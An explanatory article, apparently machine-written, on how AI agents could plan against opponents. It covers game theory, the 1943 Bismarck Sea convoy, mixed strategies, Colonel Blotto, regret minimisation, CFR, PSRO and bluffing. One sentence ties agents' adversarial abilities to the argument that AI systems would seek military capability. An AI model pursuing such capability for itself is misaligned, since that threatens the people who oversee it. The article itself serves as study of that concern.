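# How AI agents could plan against opponents: game theory, military decision models and computing power

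## What makes an environment adversarial

An agent is a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a chess program or an army headquarters taken as a whole. An agent's environment is adversarial if at least one other decision-maker gains when the agent fails and can adapt to what the agent does. A rival captain, for example, might gain from sinking a ship and change course when the ship does. A storm can also sink the ship, but nobody gains from that, and the storm's path does not depend on what the ship does.

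The mathematics of planning against such opponents is game theory, which John von Neumann developed in the first half of the twentieth century. Military planners took an early interest in it. *Military Decision and Game Theory* (Haywood, 1954) analyses two battle decisions of the Second World War and argues that American commanders were already trained to reason much as von Neumann's theory recommends. One of the two cases, which concerns a Japanese convoy in the Bismarck Sea in 1943, can be described with only four numbers, and these are enough to illustrate most of the basic ideas.

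### A known world, an uncertain world and an opponent

Suppose a courier chooses each morning between two roads to the same town. The short road takes 40 minutes and the long one 60. If nothing changes, the courier faces a known world, and planning is only calculation. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of military decision-making, Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026) gives some military equivalents: the path of a shell, navigation over mapped terrain, and supply over a fixed transport network. The calculations may be long, but these problems have right answers that a computer can find.

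Now suppose snow blocks the short road one day in ten, adding an hour to the trip. The travel time is uncertain, but the courier knows the odds. The short road takes 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 46 minutes on average, which is still less than 60, so the courier should keep using it despite the occasional delay. Ogîgău-Neamțiu counts equipment failures and the weather among military problems of this sort, because past records give usable probabilities.

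Then a robber replaces the snow. At first he waits on the short road about one day in ten and delays the courier by an hour, so the courier's records look the same as they did in the winter and the average is still 46 minutes. But the robber notices that the courier always comes the same way and starts to wait there every day, so the short road now takes 100 minutes. The courier's estimate of one day in ten was based on the robber's old habits, and the courier's plan gave the robber a reason to change them.

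A planner who faces chance picks the action *a* with the highest value of Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*), where *p*(*s*) is the probability that the world is in state *s* and *u*(*a*, *s*) is how good the result is. In this formula, *p* does not depend on *a*. That is true of snow, which is equally likely whichever action the planner picks. But an opponent who can observe or anticipate *a* can respond to it, which changes *p*. A plan that was best on average under the old probabilities may then be among the worst.

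*Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, calls the mistake of treating an opponent as part of nature the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. In its example, also about roads, finding the shortest path to an objective involves one agent, but finding the safest path involves two once an adversary can make some paths unsafe. The article warns that a machine that attributes an adversary's movements to chance will fail to detect a change of plan.

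Ogîgău-Neamțiu classes opponents as "uncertainty", together with novel situations that have no precedent. A planner can't trust a list of probabilities in either case, but observation reduces ignorance of a new place, whereas an opponent can corrupt the observations. Ogîgău-Neamțiu gives the example of an army that knows its enemy predicts offensives from vehicle movements and can therefore stage them. Statistical learning relies on the assumption that future data will resemble past data, and he points out that intelligent adversaries deliberately break that assumption. This is a strong objection to forecasting an enemy's actions from its past behavior, but it has less force against a planner who works out what the enemy could do and prepares for that.

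### The vocabulary of games

The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* defines a game as a formal description of an interaction between two or more decision-makers, called players. Each player has at least two ways of acting, and the outcome depends on what all of them choose. A payoff is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for a player, and it can stand for money, minutes, ships or anything else the player cares about.

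A strategy specifies what to do in every situation that may arise. If the only decision is which of two roads to take, the strategy just names a road. A chess strategy would have to include a reply to every position the opponent could bring about, so nobody has ever written one down.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In the monograph *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, Cantwell (2003), a US Army officer, compares this to a poker pot, where the winner takes what the loser put in. Wars as a whole are seldom zero-sum, because both sides usually prefer some settlements to mutual ruin, but a single engagement over a narrow stake can come close.

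A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium can still be worse for every player than another outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners who cannot communicate each decide whether to testify against the other. If both stay silent, they serve one year each, and if both testify, they serve two years each. If only one testifies, he goes free and the other serves three years. Testifying saves a prisoner a year whatever the other does, so in equilibrium both testify, although both would be better off if both stayed silent. In a two-player zero-sum game, no outcome is better for both players than another, and all equilibria give the same payoff, called the value of the game.

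Hidden information is what one player knows and another does not, such as where forces are. Players must therefore reason about each other's beliefs as well as their options. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming* describes estimates of estimates: an agent should move more cautiously if it believes the adversary knows which hazards the agent has failed to see.

### The convoy in the Bismarck Sea

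*Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* (Bainbridge, 2016) retells the 1943 case for high-school classes and sets out its assumptions. The Japanese navy had orders to carry troops from Rabaul, on the island of New Britain, to Lae in New Guinea. The Americans knew the port of departure, the destination and the date from radio intercepts, but not whether the ships would pass north or south of New Britain.

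The voyage took three days by either route. The Japanese had too few escorts to split the convoy. The Americans had enough aircraft to scout both routes but could station their main force on only one, and if the convoy turned up on the other, moving the force would take a day. Both sides expected clear skies in the south and a storm in the north that would hide the ships for the whole first day. Both also expected damage to rise in proportion to the time under attack, so the payoff can be measured in days of bombing, which the Americans want to maximize and the Japanese to minimize.

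Each of the four results is three days of bombing minus the days the Americans lose. If both sides go north, the Americans lose one day to the storm and have two left. If the Americans search north and the convoy goes south, they lose one day moving the aircraft and again have two left. If the Americans search south and the convoy goes north, they lose one day to the storm and another to the move, and have one left. If both go south, the Americans have all three days.

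| Days of bombing | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south | Fewest days possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans search north | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Americans search south | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The two routes are equally bad for the Japanese if the Americans search in the north, but the northern route saves two days of bombing if the Americans search in the south. Sailing north is never worse and sometimes much better, so game theorists say that it dominates sailing south. The Americans can follow this reasoning too, and against a convoy in the north they get two days of bombing by searching north and one by searching south. So both sides go north. Neither side can do better by changing its choice alone, which makes the pair of choices an equilibrium, and the value of the game is two days of bombing.

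Bainbridge adds up the American rows, gets four days for each, and concludes that the table alone does not show which choice is best for the Americans. That is correct only if the convoy is equally likely to take either route. The Americans can use the last column to decide without guessing how the Japanese will reason. Searching north guarantees two days, while searching south guarantees only one.

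The same figures show how an average can mislead. A Japanese convoy to Lae that January had kept close to the south coast of New Britain. An analyst who relied on that precedent might have put the chance of a southern route at 60 per cent. Searching south would then give an expected 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 days of bombing, slightly more than the two days from searching north. But a Japanese commander who expected his enemy to rely on the precedent would have sailed north and faced only one day of bombing.

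Both sides went north. Between 2 and 4 March, Allied attacks sank all eight transports and four of the eight destroyers. The Japanese commander lost most of his fleet even though he had chosen his equilibrium strategy. Such a strategy limits the damage only among the options in the game, and staying in port was not one of them. Days of bombing were also a poor measure of the damage to expect. In January some 400 Allied sorties had sunk only two ships, but since then the aircrews had trained to attack at very low level, and each day under attack had become far more deadly. The Japanese chose the northern route partly for the weather and partly because they hoped the Allies would mistake their destination for Madang, further up the coast. The two-by-two table is a fair model of the choice of route, but it leaves out most of what made the battle so lopsided.

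### What an enemy can do and what he is expected to do

Haywood used such tables to examine a rule in the American military doctrine of his day, which was that a commander should select the course of action with "the greatest promise of success in view of the enemy's capabilities". A course of action is one candidate plan, covering who does what, where, when and to what end. In the convoy example, a commander following the rule chooses the search with the best worst-case result. The last column of the table lists these worst cases, and the best of them comes from searching north.

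Alternatively, the commander can plan on intentions, estimating what the enemy will do and picking the best response. Haywood called the existing doctrine conservative but did not claim that departing from it was always wrong. He argued that game theory lets a commander calculate the risk of doing so. In the convoy example, a commander who bets on the southern route gains a day if he is right (three instead of two) and loses a day if he is wrong (one instead of two), so the bet is worthwhile only if the chance of a southern route is above one half. But the Japanese commander controls that chance and has good reason to lower it.

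Caution can also reduce what a commander achieves. If the convoy had gone south, a commander who planned on capabilities would have given up a third of the available bombing. Better intelligence makes that loss harder to justify, because a side that can read its enemy's orders doesn't need to prepare for everything the enemy could do. Intelligence has also complicated Haywood's own material. *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence* (Ravid, 1990) returned to it after facts had emerged, long after 1954, that in Ravid's view bear on the core of Haywood's paper. In the Bismarck Sea, though, knowing the route in advance would not have helped the Americans against a convoy that went north, since they got their two days of bombing there without it. The Japanese could have announced the northern route and been no worse off. The courier can't safely announce a route, because the robber will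 be waiting on whichever road the courier names.

Ogîgău-Neamțiu objects more generally that game theory assumes rational players who know each other's payoffs and strategies, while real leaders misperceive their situation, act on ideology and decide through quarrelling organisations. This is a strong objection to using the theory to predict an enemy, but it matters less for the guarantee in the last column, because searching north yields at least two days of bombing however the Japanese admiral makes his decision.

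The guarantee depends on having the right payoffs. Cantwell regards solving a small zero-sum game as the easy part and asks how a staff can reduce a complex military situation to a payoff table. He proposes a ten-step method for assigning what he and Haywood call "military worth" to each pairing of plans, and applies it to the Tannenberg campaign of 1914. Small errors in the payoffs can change the character of a game, and in the convoy example one wrong weather forecast would be enough. Without the storm, the payoffs in the northern column would be 3 and 2 instead of 2 and 1. The Americans would then want to match the convoy's route, the Japanese would want to avoid a match, and no pair of fixed choices would be an equilibrium.

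### Military decision algorithms

The phrase "military decision algorithms" covers three bodies of work that developed largely separately. One consists of combat models, which are equations or programs that estimate how a fight affects each side. For example, Taylor (1970), in *Application of Differential Games to Problems of Military Conflict*, used Lanchester-type equations, which relate each side's losses to the other side's strength, to study how a commander should allocate forces during a fight.

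Resource allocation is the problem of dividing limited resources among places or tasks while an opponent divides theirs. In *A Game Theory Model of Convoy Routing*, condensed from a 1953 study for the US Navy, one player distributes merchant ships and escorts over several routes while the other distributes submarines. One of the paper's results is a "virtual cost" for each route.

Staff planning procedures are algorithms that people carry out. The US Army's has seven steps, from receiving the mission to producing orders, in which the staff draws up several courses of action, wargames them and compares them. Cantwell found that the 1950 version had five steps and that the two added later did not change how the decision is made. He also found that, half a century after Haywood's work, the Army still had no prescribed method for choosing among the courses of action once a staff had compared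 them.

### What an agent would need

The convoy problem is about as easy as an adversarial problem gets, because it has three features that spare an agent abilities it would need elsewhere. First, it has an equilibrium in which each side makes a fixed choice. Without such an equilibrium, an agent has to find a strategy that an opponent cannot exploit even after studying it, which usually means choosing at random with carefully set probabilities. Second, both sides knew the same facts, apart from the route itself. When the sides know different facts, the agent must bluff and allow for its opponent's bluffs. Third, the problem has only four possible outcomes. A campaign has more possible continuations than any machine can list, so the agent needs computing power and must know where to use it.

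Somebody also had to supply the numbers and the options, which an agent in a real conflict would have to work out itself. It would need models of combat to estimate the losses from each clash, and a way to generate and compare courses of action while there is still time to act. It would benefit from recognising an opponent who plays badly, because the cautious choice does not exploit that opponent's mistakes. Outside zero-sum games, it would have to handle threats, commitments and bargaining. It might have to do all this without a rulebook or an accurate simulator (a program that reliably computes the results of each side's actions). Whether an agent with all these abilities would win real conflicts is a separate question that matters for the argument that AI systems would seek military capability.

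## Equilibrium: strategies an opponent cannot exploit

Without the storm, the convoy game has no equilibrium in fixed choices, but each side can choose at random instead. If the Americans decide by coin toss, they get three days of bombing half the time and two days the other half, an average of 2.5 days whichever route the Japanese take. A rule that chooses among actions at random with set probabilities is called a mixed strategy. The right probabilities are seldom equal, and finding them takes a small calculation.

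### Two targets and one guard

An attacker can strike one of two targets and a defender can guard one of them. Target A is worth 3 to the attacker, target B is worth 1, and a guarded target yields 0. The game is zero-sum, so the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

| Attacker's gain | Defender guards A | Defender guards B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes A | 0 | 3 |
| Attacker strikes B | 1 | 0 |

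If the defender always guards A, the attacker strikes B. The defender then wants to guard B, so the attacker wants to strike A, and the defender wants to guard A again. With fixed choices only, the defender can limit the loss to 1 by guarding A, and the attacker cannot guarantee any gain.

If the defender guards A with probability *q*, a strike on A gains 3(1 − *q*) on average and a strike on B gains *q*. The attacker will pick the larger, so the defender should make the larger as small as possible, which happens when the two are equal. Solving 3(1 − *q*) = *q* gives *q* = 3/4, and either strike then gains 3/4. The attacker can reason the same way. If he strikes A with probability *p*, he gains 1 − *p* on average when the defender guards A and 3*p* when the defender guards B. These are equal at *p* = 1/4, and the gain is again 3/4.

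So the attacker chooses B, the less valuable target, three times out of four, because the defender is usually guarding A. If A were worth 9, the defender would guard it nine times in ten, the attacker would strike it only one time in ten, and the attacker's average gain would be 0.9. However valuable A becomes, the average gain stays below 1, the value of B.

### What the minimax theorem guarantees

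The defender's calculation and the attacker's arrived at the same number. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that this always happens in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options. Write *x* for the attacker's probabilities, *y* for the defender's and *u*(*x*, *y*) for the attacker's average gain. The minimax theorem is then

max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = *v*

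On the left side of the equation, the attacker commits to his probabilities and the defender replies in the most damaging way. On the right, the defender commits and the attacker replies. In the two-target game, the two sides equal 0 and 1 when the players must make fixed choices. When they can randomize, both sides equal *v* = 3/4, the value of the game. A maxmin strategy is one that secures the best worst case for the player using it. Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues (2016) point out in *Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game* that two strategies form an equilibrium of a zero-sum game exactly when both are maxmin strategies.

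The defender therefore doesn't need to know what kind of attacker he faces. Guarding A three times in four holds the average loss to 3/4 however skilled the attacker is, even if he has read the defender's instructions. The defender can publish the probabilities as long as he keeps the result of each day's draw secret. The courier can also safely announce that he chooses his road by coin toss. If meeting the robber adds an hour on either road, the average trip takes 80 minutes wherever the robber waits, down from 100.

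The guarantee applies only to the average loss. When both sides play their equilibrium strategies, the defender still loses the full 3 on one day in sixteen. If the defender could not survive that loss, the table should give it a larger value. The defender's equilibrium strategy also doesn't take advantage of an attacker's mistakes in this game. An attacker who strikes A every day still gains 3/4 on average against it, although a defender who noticed the habit could reduce that gain to zero by departing from equilibrium.

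### Measuring the cost of a wrong strategy

A strategy's exploitability is how much more it loses against an opponent's best response than the defender would lose at equilibrium. If the defender always guards A, the attacker's best response is to strike B, which gains 1, so the exploitability is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. A defender who guards each target half the time loses 1.5 on average if the attacker strikes A and 0.5 if the attacker strikes B. The attacker therefore strikes A, and the exploitability is 1.5 − 3/4 = 3/4. This is three times as exploitable as always guarding A, so randomizing with the wrong probabilities can be worse than not randomizing.

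In larger games nobody knows the value in advance, and researchers use a measure that doesn't need it. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define the exploitability of a pair of strategies as

[max over *x*′ of *u*(*x*′, *y*) − min over *y*′ of *u*(*x*, *y*′)] / 2

The exploitability of a pair of strategies is what a worst-case opponent would win on average by playing each side in half the games. If both players in the two-target game choose by coin toss, the best attacker gains 1.5 against the coin-tossing defender, and the best defender holds the coin-tossing attacker to 0.5. The pair's exploitability is (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5, which is also the average of the two players' individual exploitabilities, 3/4 and 1/4. An exploitability of zero means that the pair is an equilibrium.

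### Colonel Blotto and the problem of size

The two-target game has four outcomes. In 1921, Émile Borel described a game with rules that are almost as simple, but it cannot be solved by hand. In this game, Colonel Blotto, two commanders each divide a fixed number of units among several battlefields without seeing the other's choice. Whoever puts more units on a field wins it, they split it if they tie, and each commander's payoff is the number of fields won.

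Every fixed division loses to some other division. With 100 units and five fields, putting 20 on each field loses four fields to a commander who gives up the first and puts 25 on each of the others. That division loses four fields to one that puts 1 on the first, none on the second and 33 on each of the rest. A good strategy therefore has to choose at random among several divisions, and the question is how many it needs.

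The number of ways to divide *N* units among *K* fields is the binomial coefficient C(*N* + *K* − 1, *K* − 1). For 100 units and five fields it is C(104, 4) = 4,598,126. A payoff table with a row for each of one side's allocations and a column for each of the other's would have about 21 trillion entries.

The game still has a simple solution when the commanders can divide their forces into fractions of any size, have 100 units each, and compete over five equally valuable fields. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026) describes an equilibrium for such balanced cases. The commander draws each field's amount at random, with every value from 0 to 40 units equally likely, and links the five draws so that they always add up to 100. An opponent who puts *z* units on a field wins it with probability at most *z*/40. The opponent's 100 units therefore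 win at most 2.5 fields on average, which is an even share.

Bichler and Ghosh also give an efficient method for approximating an equilibrium when budgets and battlefield values are far out of balance. They show that an obvious shortcut, restricting both sides to a grid of allowed amounts and solving that game instead, can fail. In one game with two battlefields, an exact equilibrium of the grid version loses a twelfth of the total value to an opponent who uses an amount between the grid points. Making the grid finer does not help, because a grid strategy puts non-negligible probability on particular amounts, and an opponent who slightly exceeds one of them turns ties into wins. An equilibrium strategy is guaranteed to be unexploitable only against the options in the model, and a real opponent may have others.

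### Linear programming

A linear program minimizes or maximizes a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. In the two-target game, the defender chooses *q* and *v* to make *v* as small as possible while 3(1 − *q*) ≤ *v* and *q* ≤ *v*, with *q* between 0 and 1. In general, the program has one unknown probability for each of the planner's options and one limit for each of the opponent's. Standard software solves linear programs exactly, but written out this way, the program for Colonel Blotto has millions of unknowns and millions of limits.

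The program can be much smaller because the average payoff depends only on how often a strategy puts each number of units on each field. For 100 units and five fields, that is 101 × 5 = 505 probabilities. However, some lists of 505 probabilities do not match any strategy that stays within the budget.

Behnezhad and colleagues handle the budget by treating each allocation as a path. The path starts at zero, passes through a point after each field that marks the total units used so far, and ends where all the units are used. A mixed strategy is then a total flow of one divided among many paths, and the constraints only have to keep the flow into each point along the way equal to the flow out. For 100 units and five fields, this needs at most 25,755 links in place of 4.6 million allocations. The opponent's best response is the most profitable path through a similar network. Behnezhad and colleagues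 call an earlier polynomial method practically impossible to run, because its running time grew with the twelfth power of the number of troops.

### Regret matching

Linear programming needs the whole game written down. Another family of methods starts from bad strategies and improves them by repeated play. The simplest is regret matching, in which both players go through the same steps in every round:

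1. Work out what each option would have earned against the opponent's current probabilities.
2. Subtract what the current mixture did earn. The difference is the regret for not having played that option.
3. Add it to a running total for the option.
4. In the next round, play the options with positive totals in proportion to those totals, or all options equally if no total is positive.

Suppose both sides in the two-target game choose a target by coin toss in round one. The attacker gains 1 on average. He would have gained 1.5 by striking only A and 0.5 by striking only B, so his regrets are +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and in round two he strikes only A. The defender loses 1 on average and would have lost 0.5 by guarding only A and 1.5 by guarding only B, so in round two the defender guards only A.

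| Round | Chance of striking A | Chance of guarding A | Attacker's totals for A and B | Defender's totals for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | +0.5, −0.5 | +0.5, −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | +0.5, +0.5 | +0.5, −3.5 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0, +1 | +0.5, −4.5 |

Each player's average strategy over all rounds approaches equilibrium, although the strategies in single rounds do not settle. From round four to round eight, the attacker strikes only B and the defender guards only A, and then the defender shifts towards B. After three rounds, the attacker has struck A with an average probability of 2/3 and the defender has guarded it with an average probability of 5/6. The exploitability of this pair of averages is 0.25, half of what it was when both players tossed a coin. It is about 0.09 after eight rounds, then fluctuates but tends to zero.

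This happens because, in a zero-sum game, the two players' average regrets always have the same sum as the exploitabilities of their average strategies, so reducing average regret reduces exploitability. After three rounds the attacker's largest total regret is 1 and the defender's is 0.5, or 1/3 and 1/6 per round, which add up to 1/2. The exploitabilities of their average strategies are 5/12 and 1/12, which also add up to 1/2. The usual form of the result, given in *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025), is that if neither player's average regret exceeds ε, the average strategies form an equilibrium to within 2ε.

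### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Most contests run over many moves, and the players know different things. A strategy then has to give a probability for each action at every information set, which is a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, runs a separate copy of regret matching at each information set.

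CFR weights payoffs so that the copies add up to a good strategy for the whole game. For each action at an information set, the program computes the average payoff of taking it, multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent's choices would bring the game to that point. It leaves out the probability that the player's own choices would lead there, which is why the value is called "counterfactual". If it included that probability, a player who never entered some line of play would record no regret there and would never learn how good it could be. The program then subtracts the value of the current mixture, adds the result to the action's running total of regret and updates the probabilities by regret matching. After many passes through the game, it outputs the average strategy.

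A later variant, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero after every round. The two-target run shows why this can help. The defender's total for guarding B had fallen to −4.5 by round three, so the defender did not guard B again until round nine, even though the attacker struck only B from round four on. With the reset, the defender starts guarding B in round five. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the program Cepheus used CFR+ in 2015 to essentially solve a two-player form of poker with about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> states. Its exploitability was below a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per game.

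Researchers are still finding better update rules, and they have recently used programs to search for them. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had a language model repeatedly rewrite the code of CFR+ and kept the versions that lowered exploitability. The best version had lower exploitability than established variants on 15 of 18 small games. Its most important change was to leave the first 500 rounds out of the average. Ordinary averaging includes early mistakes, whose effect fades slowly, as with the opening coin toss in the two-target run. Many of the other changes were specific to the four games used in the search, and a simpler version without them did slightly better on the other games.

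### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

CFR still visits every information set. The double oracle method, from 2003, assumes that good play needs only a small share of the available strategies. Each side starts with a handful. The program solves the small game made of these, then searches all possible strategies for each side's best response to the other's mixture. It adds the new strategies and repeats. When neither side can find an improvement, the program stops with an equilibrium of the full game.

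In the two-target game, suppose the attacker starts with only "strike A" and the defender with only "guard A". The attacker's best response is to strike B, so the program adds that. The attacker now always strikes B, so the program adds the defender's best response, "guard B". The table is then complete, and its solution is the familiar 3/4. In a game this small, the method ends up adding every strategy. In Colonel Blotto, the hope is that it stops long before it has added 4.6 million allocations, though it is slow in some games.

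Finding an exact best response is impossible in many large games, so policy-space response oracles (PSRO) train a neural network to find a good response instead. "Policy" is the machine-learning word for a strategy. The network trains against the opponent's current mixture of strategies until it can beat that mixture, and then it is added to the pool. The program fills in the payoff table by playing every pair of strategies against each other in a simulator.

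*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) reports that filling in that table takes most of the computing time. Solving the table takes milliseconds, but estimating each entry takes many simulator runs, and doubling both pools quadruples the number of entries. The estimates also contain errors. Earlier work showed that if every entry is within τ of its true value, neither player can gain more than 2τ by abandoning the computed equilibrium. Lanier and colleagues prove a tighter bound, in which an error matters only to the extent that the opponent's equilibrium strategy uses that entry. Their method therefore simulates the entries that matter and predicts the rest.

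PSRO also depends on the quality of the learning inside it. Jiang (2026), in *UC-PSRO*, used it to produce courses of action for a simulated swarm of 25 drones facing a defended objective. A simple rule-based controller completed the mission every time, the best learned method at most 62 per cent of the time, and the full system with PSRO about 1 per cent. The full system also had to learn to follow commanders' changing priorities, and a version with that feature but without PSRO did almost as badly, so the failure cannot be attributed to PSRO alone. Jiang also found no reliable reduction in exploitability from PSRO, but estimated exploitability by training an opponent, and a poorly trained opponent will make any strategy look safe. This was one author's study on a single consumer graphics card, and a larger training budget might change the result.

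### Do the specialised methods earn their keep?

Rudolph and colleagues removed that problem by computing exact best responses in five games large enough to test learning systems. One was a version of liar's dice, and the other four were forms of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million information sets, compared with 936 in Leduc hold'em, the toy poker game used in many earlier studies.

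Rudolph and colleagues wanted to know whether generic policy-gradient methods could perform as well as methods built for games. A policy-gradient method plays a neural network against a copy of itself (self-play) and raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Plain self-play tends to cycle between strategies, as single rounds of regret matching do, so many researchers had dismissed it for games with hidden information. They had instead built learning versions of CFR, double oracle and fictitious play, an older method in which each side responds to the opponent's average past strategy. But common policy-gradient methods already include two stabilisers, a bonus for keeping the strategy random and a limit on how far one update can move it. The team suspected that earlier studies had set the bonus too low.

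A study compared seven algorithms in 7,000 training runs, giving each the same amount of tuning. The three generic policy-gradient methods did best, with roughly equal results. The learning versions of double oracle (PSRO) and CFR were mostly far behind, and the learning version of fictitious play matched the top three in only a few cases. The randomness bonus worked best between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software packages set it at 0.01 or less.

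The evidence that generic learning beats game-theoretic methods is limited. Rudolph and colleagues stress that four of their five games resemble each other, they tested one representative of each specialised family out of dozens, and every run stopped at 10 million steps. The comparison also covers only methods that use neural networks. In the same study, ordinary CFR variants that store a number for every information set did far better wherever the game fitted in memory. In phantom tic-tac-toe, one such variant reached an exploitability of 0.0004, while a leading policy-gradient method had an approximate exploitability of 0.14. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, 0.14 means that a perfect opponent would win about 57 games for every 43 it lost.

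Later work has strengthened the case for the simple methods. An equilibrium strategy stays random however long training lasts, so the random choices that follow an action keep adding noise to the estimate of how good it was. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, average over those later choices instead of sampling them, and cut exploitability by more than 15 per cent in three of the same games. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for an online war game with hidden armies by having it play against its current self, without a pool of past opponents. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These scores show that it is strong against those players, but its exploitability remains unknown because nobody can compute a best response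 in a game of that size.

### Three players, or payoffs that are not opposed

Everything so far assumes two players whose payoffs are exact opposites. Without that assumption, equilibria still exist, but a player who follows an equilibrium strategy is no longer guaranteed the equilibrium payoff.

In a variant of the two-target game, the attacker still gains 3 from A and 1 from B, but the defender now loses only 1 if A falls and 3 if B does. Perhaps A is a famous monument and B a power station. The defender's equilibrium probabilities must leave the attacker indifferent between the targets, so they depend on the attacker's payoffs. Those have not changed, so the defender still guards A three times in four. The attacker must leave the defender indifferent between guarding A and guarding B, so he now strikes A three times in four, and the defender loses 3/4 on average.

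But the attacker gains 3/4 from either target, so he has no reason to keep to those probabilities. If he strikes B every time, he still gains 3/4, but the defender loses 3 × 3/4 = 2.25, three times the equilibrium loss. The equilibrium strategy was safe in the original game because an attacker could not hurt the defender more without gaining more himself. Lanier and colleagues recommend using the defender's equilibrium strategy because no attacker can exploit it by more than its exploitability. In their games, however, the payoffs are not opposed, so this bound limits what an attacker can gain by deviating, not what the defender can lose.

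The guarantee can fail with three players, even when all payoffs sum to zero. Suppose three players each show heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, he pays each of them 1, and if all three match, nobody pays. When everyone tosses a fair coin, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and each breaks even on average. But if two of them show heads every time, the third, still tossing his coin, is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 per round on average. No other strategy would guarantee him a better result, since the pair could always show whichever side he shows less often. Fan and Farina define exploitability for any number of players as the average amount a player could gain by deviating alone. The three coin tosses have zero exploitability by this definition, because it doesn't count what two players could gain by deviating together.

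Equilibria also become much harder to compute in such games. *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (Pollatos and Kontogiannis, 2026) proves this for versions of Colonel Blotto with unopposed payoffs or five players. There may also be several equilibria, and strategies taken from different ones may not form an equilibrium together. Two ships meeting in a channel are safe if both keep to the right or both keep to the left, but keeping to the right does not protect a captain if the other keeps to the left. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

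A defender can restore a guaranteed limit on its average loss by ignoring the attacker's motives and solving the game as if the attacker gained exactly what the defender loses. In the example of the monument and the power station, the defender guards A one time in four and B the rest, which keeps the average loss to at most 3/4 whatever the attacker wants. The equilibrium gave the same average loss but did not guarantee it. Jiang made this simplification in the drone game so that linear programming could solve it exactly. The method follows Haywood's rule of planning on capabilities but adds probabilities, and it has the same drawback when the defender knows what the attacker wants.

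## Hidden information, bluffing and deception

In the two-target game, the attacker and the defender know the same facts and hide only their next choice. Most contests also involve hidden information, such as a hand of cards or the troops behind a hill. A player's actions may then reveal part of what he is hiding. Poker players deal with this by bluffing, and a small example is enough to work out how often they should bluff.

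### A bet the size of the pot

Two players compete for a pot worth 1. The first player is equally likely to hold a strong hand, which beats the second player's hand, or a weak one, which loses to it. Only the first player knows which he has. He can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or he can bet 1. If he bets, the second player can either fold and give up the pot or call by putting in 1 as well. After a call, the better hand takes everything.

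The first player should always bet a strong hand, because he wins at least the pot and perhaps the second player's 1 as well. It is harder to work out how often he should bet a weak hand.

If the first player never bets a weak hand, a bet shows that he has a strong one, so the second player always folds. The first player then wins 1 with a strong hand and nothing with a weak one, an average of 0.5. If he bets every weak hand, half his bets are bluffs. The second player risks 1 to win 2 by calling, so he always calls. The first player then gains 2 with a strong hand and loses 1 with a weak one, which also averages 0.5.

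The best frequency lies in between. Let *b* be the share of bets that are bluffs. A call gains 2 against a bluff and loses 1 against a strong hand, so it gains 2*b* − (1 − *b*) = 3*b* − 1 on average, while folding gains nothing. Calling and folding are equally good at *b* = 1/3, so one bet in three should be a bluff. Strong and weak hands are equally common here, so the first player gets this share by betting half of his weak hands.

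The second player also has to choose how often to call. A bluff gains 1 if he folds and loses 1 if he calls. If he calls with probability *c*, a bluff gains (1 − *c*) − *c* = 1 − 2*c* on average, which is zero at *c* = 1/2. If he called less often, the first player would bet every weak hand, and if he called more often, the first player would never bluff.

| Share of weak hands bet | Bluffs among all bets | Second player's best reply | Gain with a strong hand | Gain with a weak hand | Average gain |
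|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Fold | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half | 1/3 | Either (calls half the time) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| All | 1/2 | Call | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |

The bluffs in the middle row earn nothing on average. All of the improvement comes from the strong hands, which gain 1.5 instead of 1 because the second player can no longer safely fold every time. So the value of betting a strong hand depends on what the first player would have done with a weak one.

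The frequencies depend on the size of the bet relative to the pot. If the bet is *s* times the pot, the same calculation gives a bluffing share of *s*/(1 + 2*s*) and a calling probability of 1/(1 + *s*). A bet of twice the pot should be a bluff two times in five, and the opponent should call one time in three. For a bet of half the pot, the figures are one in four and two in three.

### Feints

The same numbers apply to a commander who can advance on an outpost with a strong or a weak column. The garrison sees dust on the road but can't tell how many men are raising it. If the garrison withdraws, the commander takes the outpost. If it fights a strong column, he captures both the outpost and the garrison. If it fights a weak column, he loses the column and the outpost holds.

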